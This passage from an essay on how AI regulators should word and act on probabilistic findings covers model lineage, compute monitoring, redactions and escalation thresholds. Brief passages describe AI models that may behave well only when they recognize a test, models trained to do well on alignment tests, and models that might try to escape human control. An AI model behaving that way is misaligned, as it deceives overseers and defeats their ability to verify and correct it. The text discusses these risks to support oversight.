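Using "unlikely" without a number would still be too precise, because the word covers 20 to 45 percent on the American scale and the evidence supports a wider range of 16 to 50 percent. When the uncertainty matters, the office should print the wider range and the assumption behind it, so that readers can dispute the assumption. It could write "about 30 percent, but anywhere from 15 to 50 depending on how common undisclosed parents are".

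The objection is much stronger for other questions about AI. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies do not make standardized claims that outsiders could cleanly verify or refute. They report results on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models just to do well on those tests. An office can check a lineage method on models with known parents, but it has no comparable set of models known to have seized control, so it should be willing to write that it has no basis for giving a probability.

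Assigning numbers can help reveal a weak step in an argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) judges it "very unlikely" that there is severe misalignment which is pervasive and unknown to the company. It supports this with four claims, two graded "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Suppose each line of evidence, taken alone, would lower the probability of such misalignment from 50 percent to 30 percent. If the four are independent, together they lower it to about 3 percent. If they all depend on one assumption that could be wrong, the probability is much closer to 30 percent.

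Anthropic acknowledges one such assumption in its limitations, where it notes that models may recognize tests more often than it believes. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test could undermine more than one of the four claims. Readers cannot tell from the words alone how much this would matter.

### Delay, evasion and dissent

A company that has broken a rule can use a hedged finding to delay action, disputing the estimate and asking for another study while it keeps selling the model. Giving the developer a deadline for producing its records, and making it an offence to miss that deadline, is a better remedy than wording the finding more strongly. The regulator can then act on a missed deadline without knowing how the developer trained Heron. Stronger wording would sometimes lead the office to accuse an innocent company.

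In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes a data center monitoring system that uses a similar rule. An operator fails the check outright if it cannot produce a record it committed to keep.

A company's refusal to hand over its logs can also be evidence of a breach. Suppose 60 percent of companies in breach would withhold their logs, and 20 percent of innocent ones would too, to protect trade secrets. The likelihood ratio is 3, so a refusal would raise the office's estimated probability of a breach from 40 percent to 67 percent. This reply to the delay objection depends on a legal duty to keep and hand over records, and without one the objection largely stands.

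Publishing the basis of a finding can also help the next violator evade detection, though how much depends on the method. A developer can easily avoid leaving a Blackwell fingerprint by switching chips before training, but hiding copied weights from a test that allows for reordering is much harder. An office can therefore publish how it compares weights and keep the details of its chip test in a confidential annex for an independent reviewer.

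The arrangement has a drawback, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had kept the right to say that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore knew what kind of evidence was missing but could not judge it for themselves. This matters because, according to METR, much of it had several plausible interpretations.

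When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, declined to provide the full report because the redacted information could help other AI developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". A second reviewer with full access, chosen by the committee rather than the company, would have been a reasonable compromise.

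Agreed wording can also hide disagreement, as "serious possibility" did on Kent's board. Probably the best reply to this objection is that requiring a number would have exposed the disagreement before the members agreed on the wording. The office should then report any disagreement that could change a decision, with the reason for it: "Five of our six analysts put the chance that Heron exceeds the threshold at about 92 percent. The sixth puts it at 60 percent because Kestrel's developer has overstated its compute before."

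Printing the sixth analyst's dissent has a disadvantage, because the company under investigation will quote it, but a dissent that leaked later would do more damage. If the report also prints the reason for the dissent, the regulator will know to check Kestrel's records.

### Matching the response to the finding

A regulator can escalate in steps, because a request for information needs less proof than an accusation. Baker and colleagues list possible responses to an ambiguous finding under an international agreement. The first is to request clarification. Inspectors could next investigate particular sites, activities or staff, and then ask for more intrusive access, such as reading the developer's code. Emergency pauses and partial penalties come last.

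The probability of a violation needed to justify each step depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If acting against an innocent developer does harm A, and failing to act against a guilty one does harm B, a step is worthwhile when that probability exceeds A ÷ (A + B). The ratios in the table are illustrative.

| Response | Harm if the developer is innocent : harm of not acting if it is guilty | Probability needed |
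|---|---|---|
| Ask for clarification | 1 : 19 | 5 percent |
| Investigate particular records or sites | 1 : 4 | 20 percent |
| Read the developer's code | 1 : 1 | 50 percent |
| Impose a fine | 19 : 1 | 95 percent |

The preliminary 40 percent for Heron's compute would justify the first two steps. The final 92 percent would justify the third, but a fine would also need a legal judgment that the developer had failed in its duty to notify.

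Emergency pauses do not fully follow this order. Baker and colleagues reserve them for extreme cases because shutting down data centers is expensive. If missing a real violation would be 99 times as harmful as a needless pause, a 1 percent chance of a violation is enough to justify a pause, but even a 92 percent chance of a late notification would not be.

Partial penalties are the most doubtful step. Baker and colleagues suggest them to deter a state or company from committing several ambiguous violations that add up to a serious one. The worry is reasonable, because if five independent findings each have a 40 percent chance of being a real violation, the chance that at least one is real is 92 percent. But a penalty for each finding would be undeserved 60 percent of the time. Several such findings are a better reason for a closer investigation than for penalties, and the burden of an investigation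 already gives developers an incentive to keep clear records.

None of these steps will work well if the parties wait until an anomaly appears to argue about what it means. In a monitored data center, a record might fail a check because of cheating, faulty software or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit, and inspectors can't tell which from the failure alone. Cankaya warns that monitoring will deter few violators if they can blame every anomaly on a malfunction, and that an agreement will collapse if inspectors treat every bug as cheating. The proposed solution is to measure the system's usual false alarms before relying on it, and to agree in advance on stages of disclosure and investigation that end by attributing each anomaly to error or malice.

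That last requirement is too optimistic because some investigations will end without an answer, as the one into the alleged Chinese test of 2020 may. The parties therefore also need a rule for cases that stay open. For example, they could agree to inspect the site more often for a year without recording a violation.

Someone auditing a finished model has even less evidence. Under Cankaya's system, a data center's operator commits to records as the work happens, and inspectors can later demand a random sample. A released file of weights comes with no such records. For Heron, the search alone could not get past 32 percent, and the regulator needed the developer's logs to learn more. Requesting the logs took little effort, and they could just as easily have cleared the developer.
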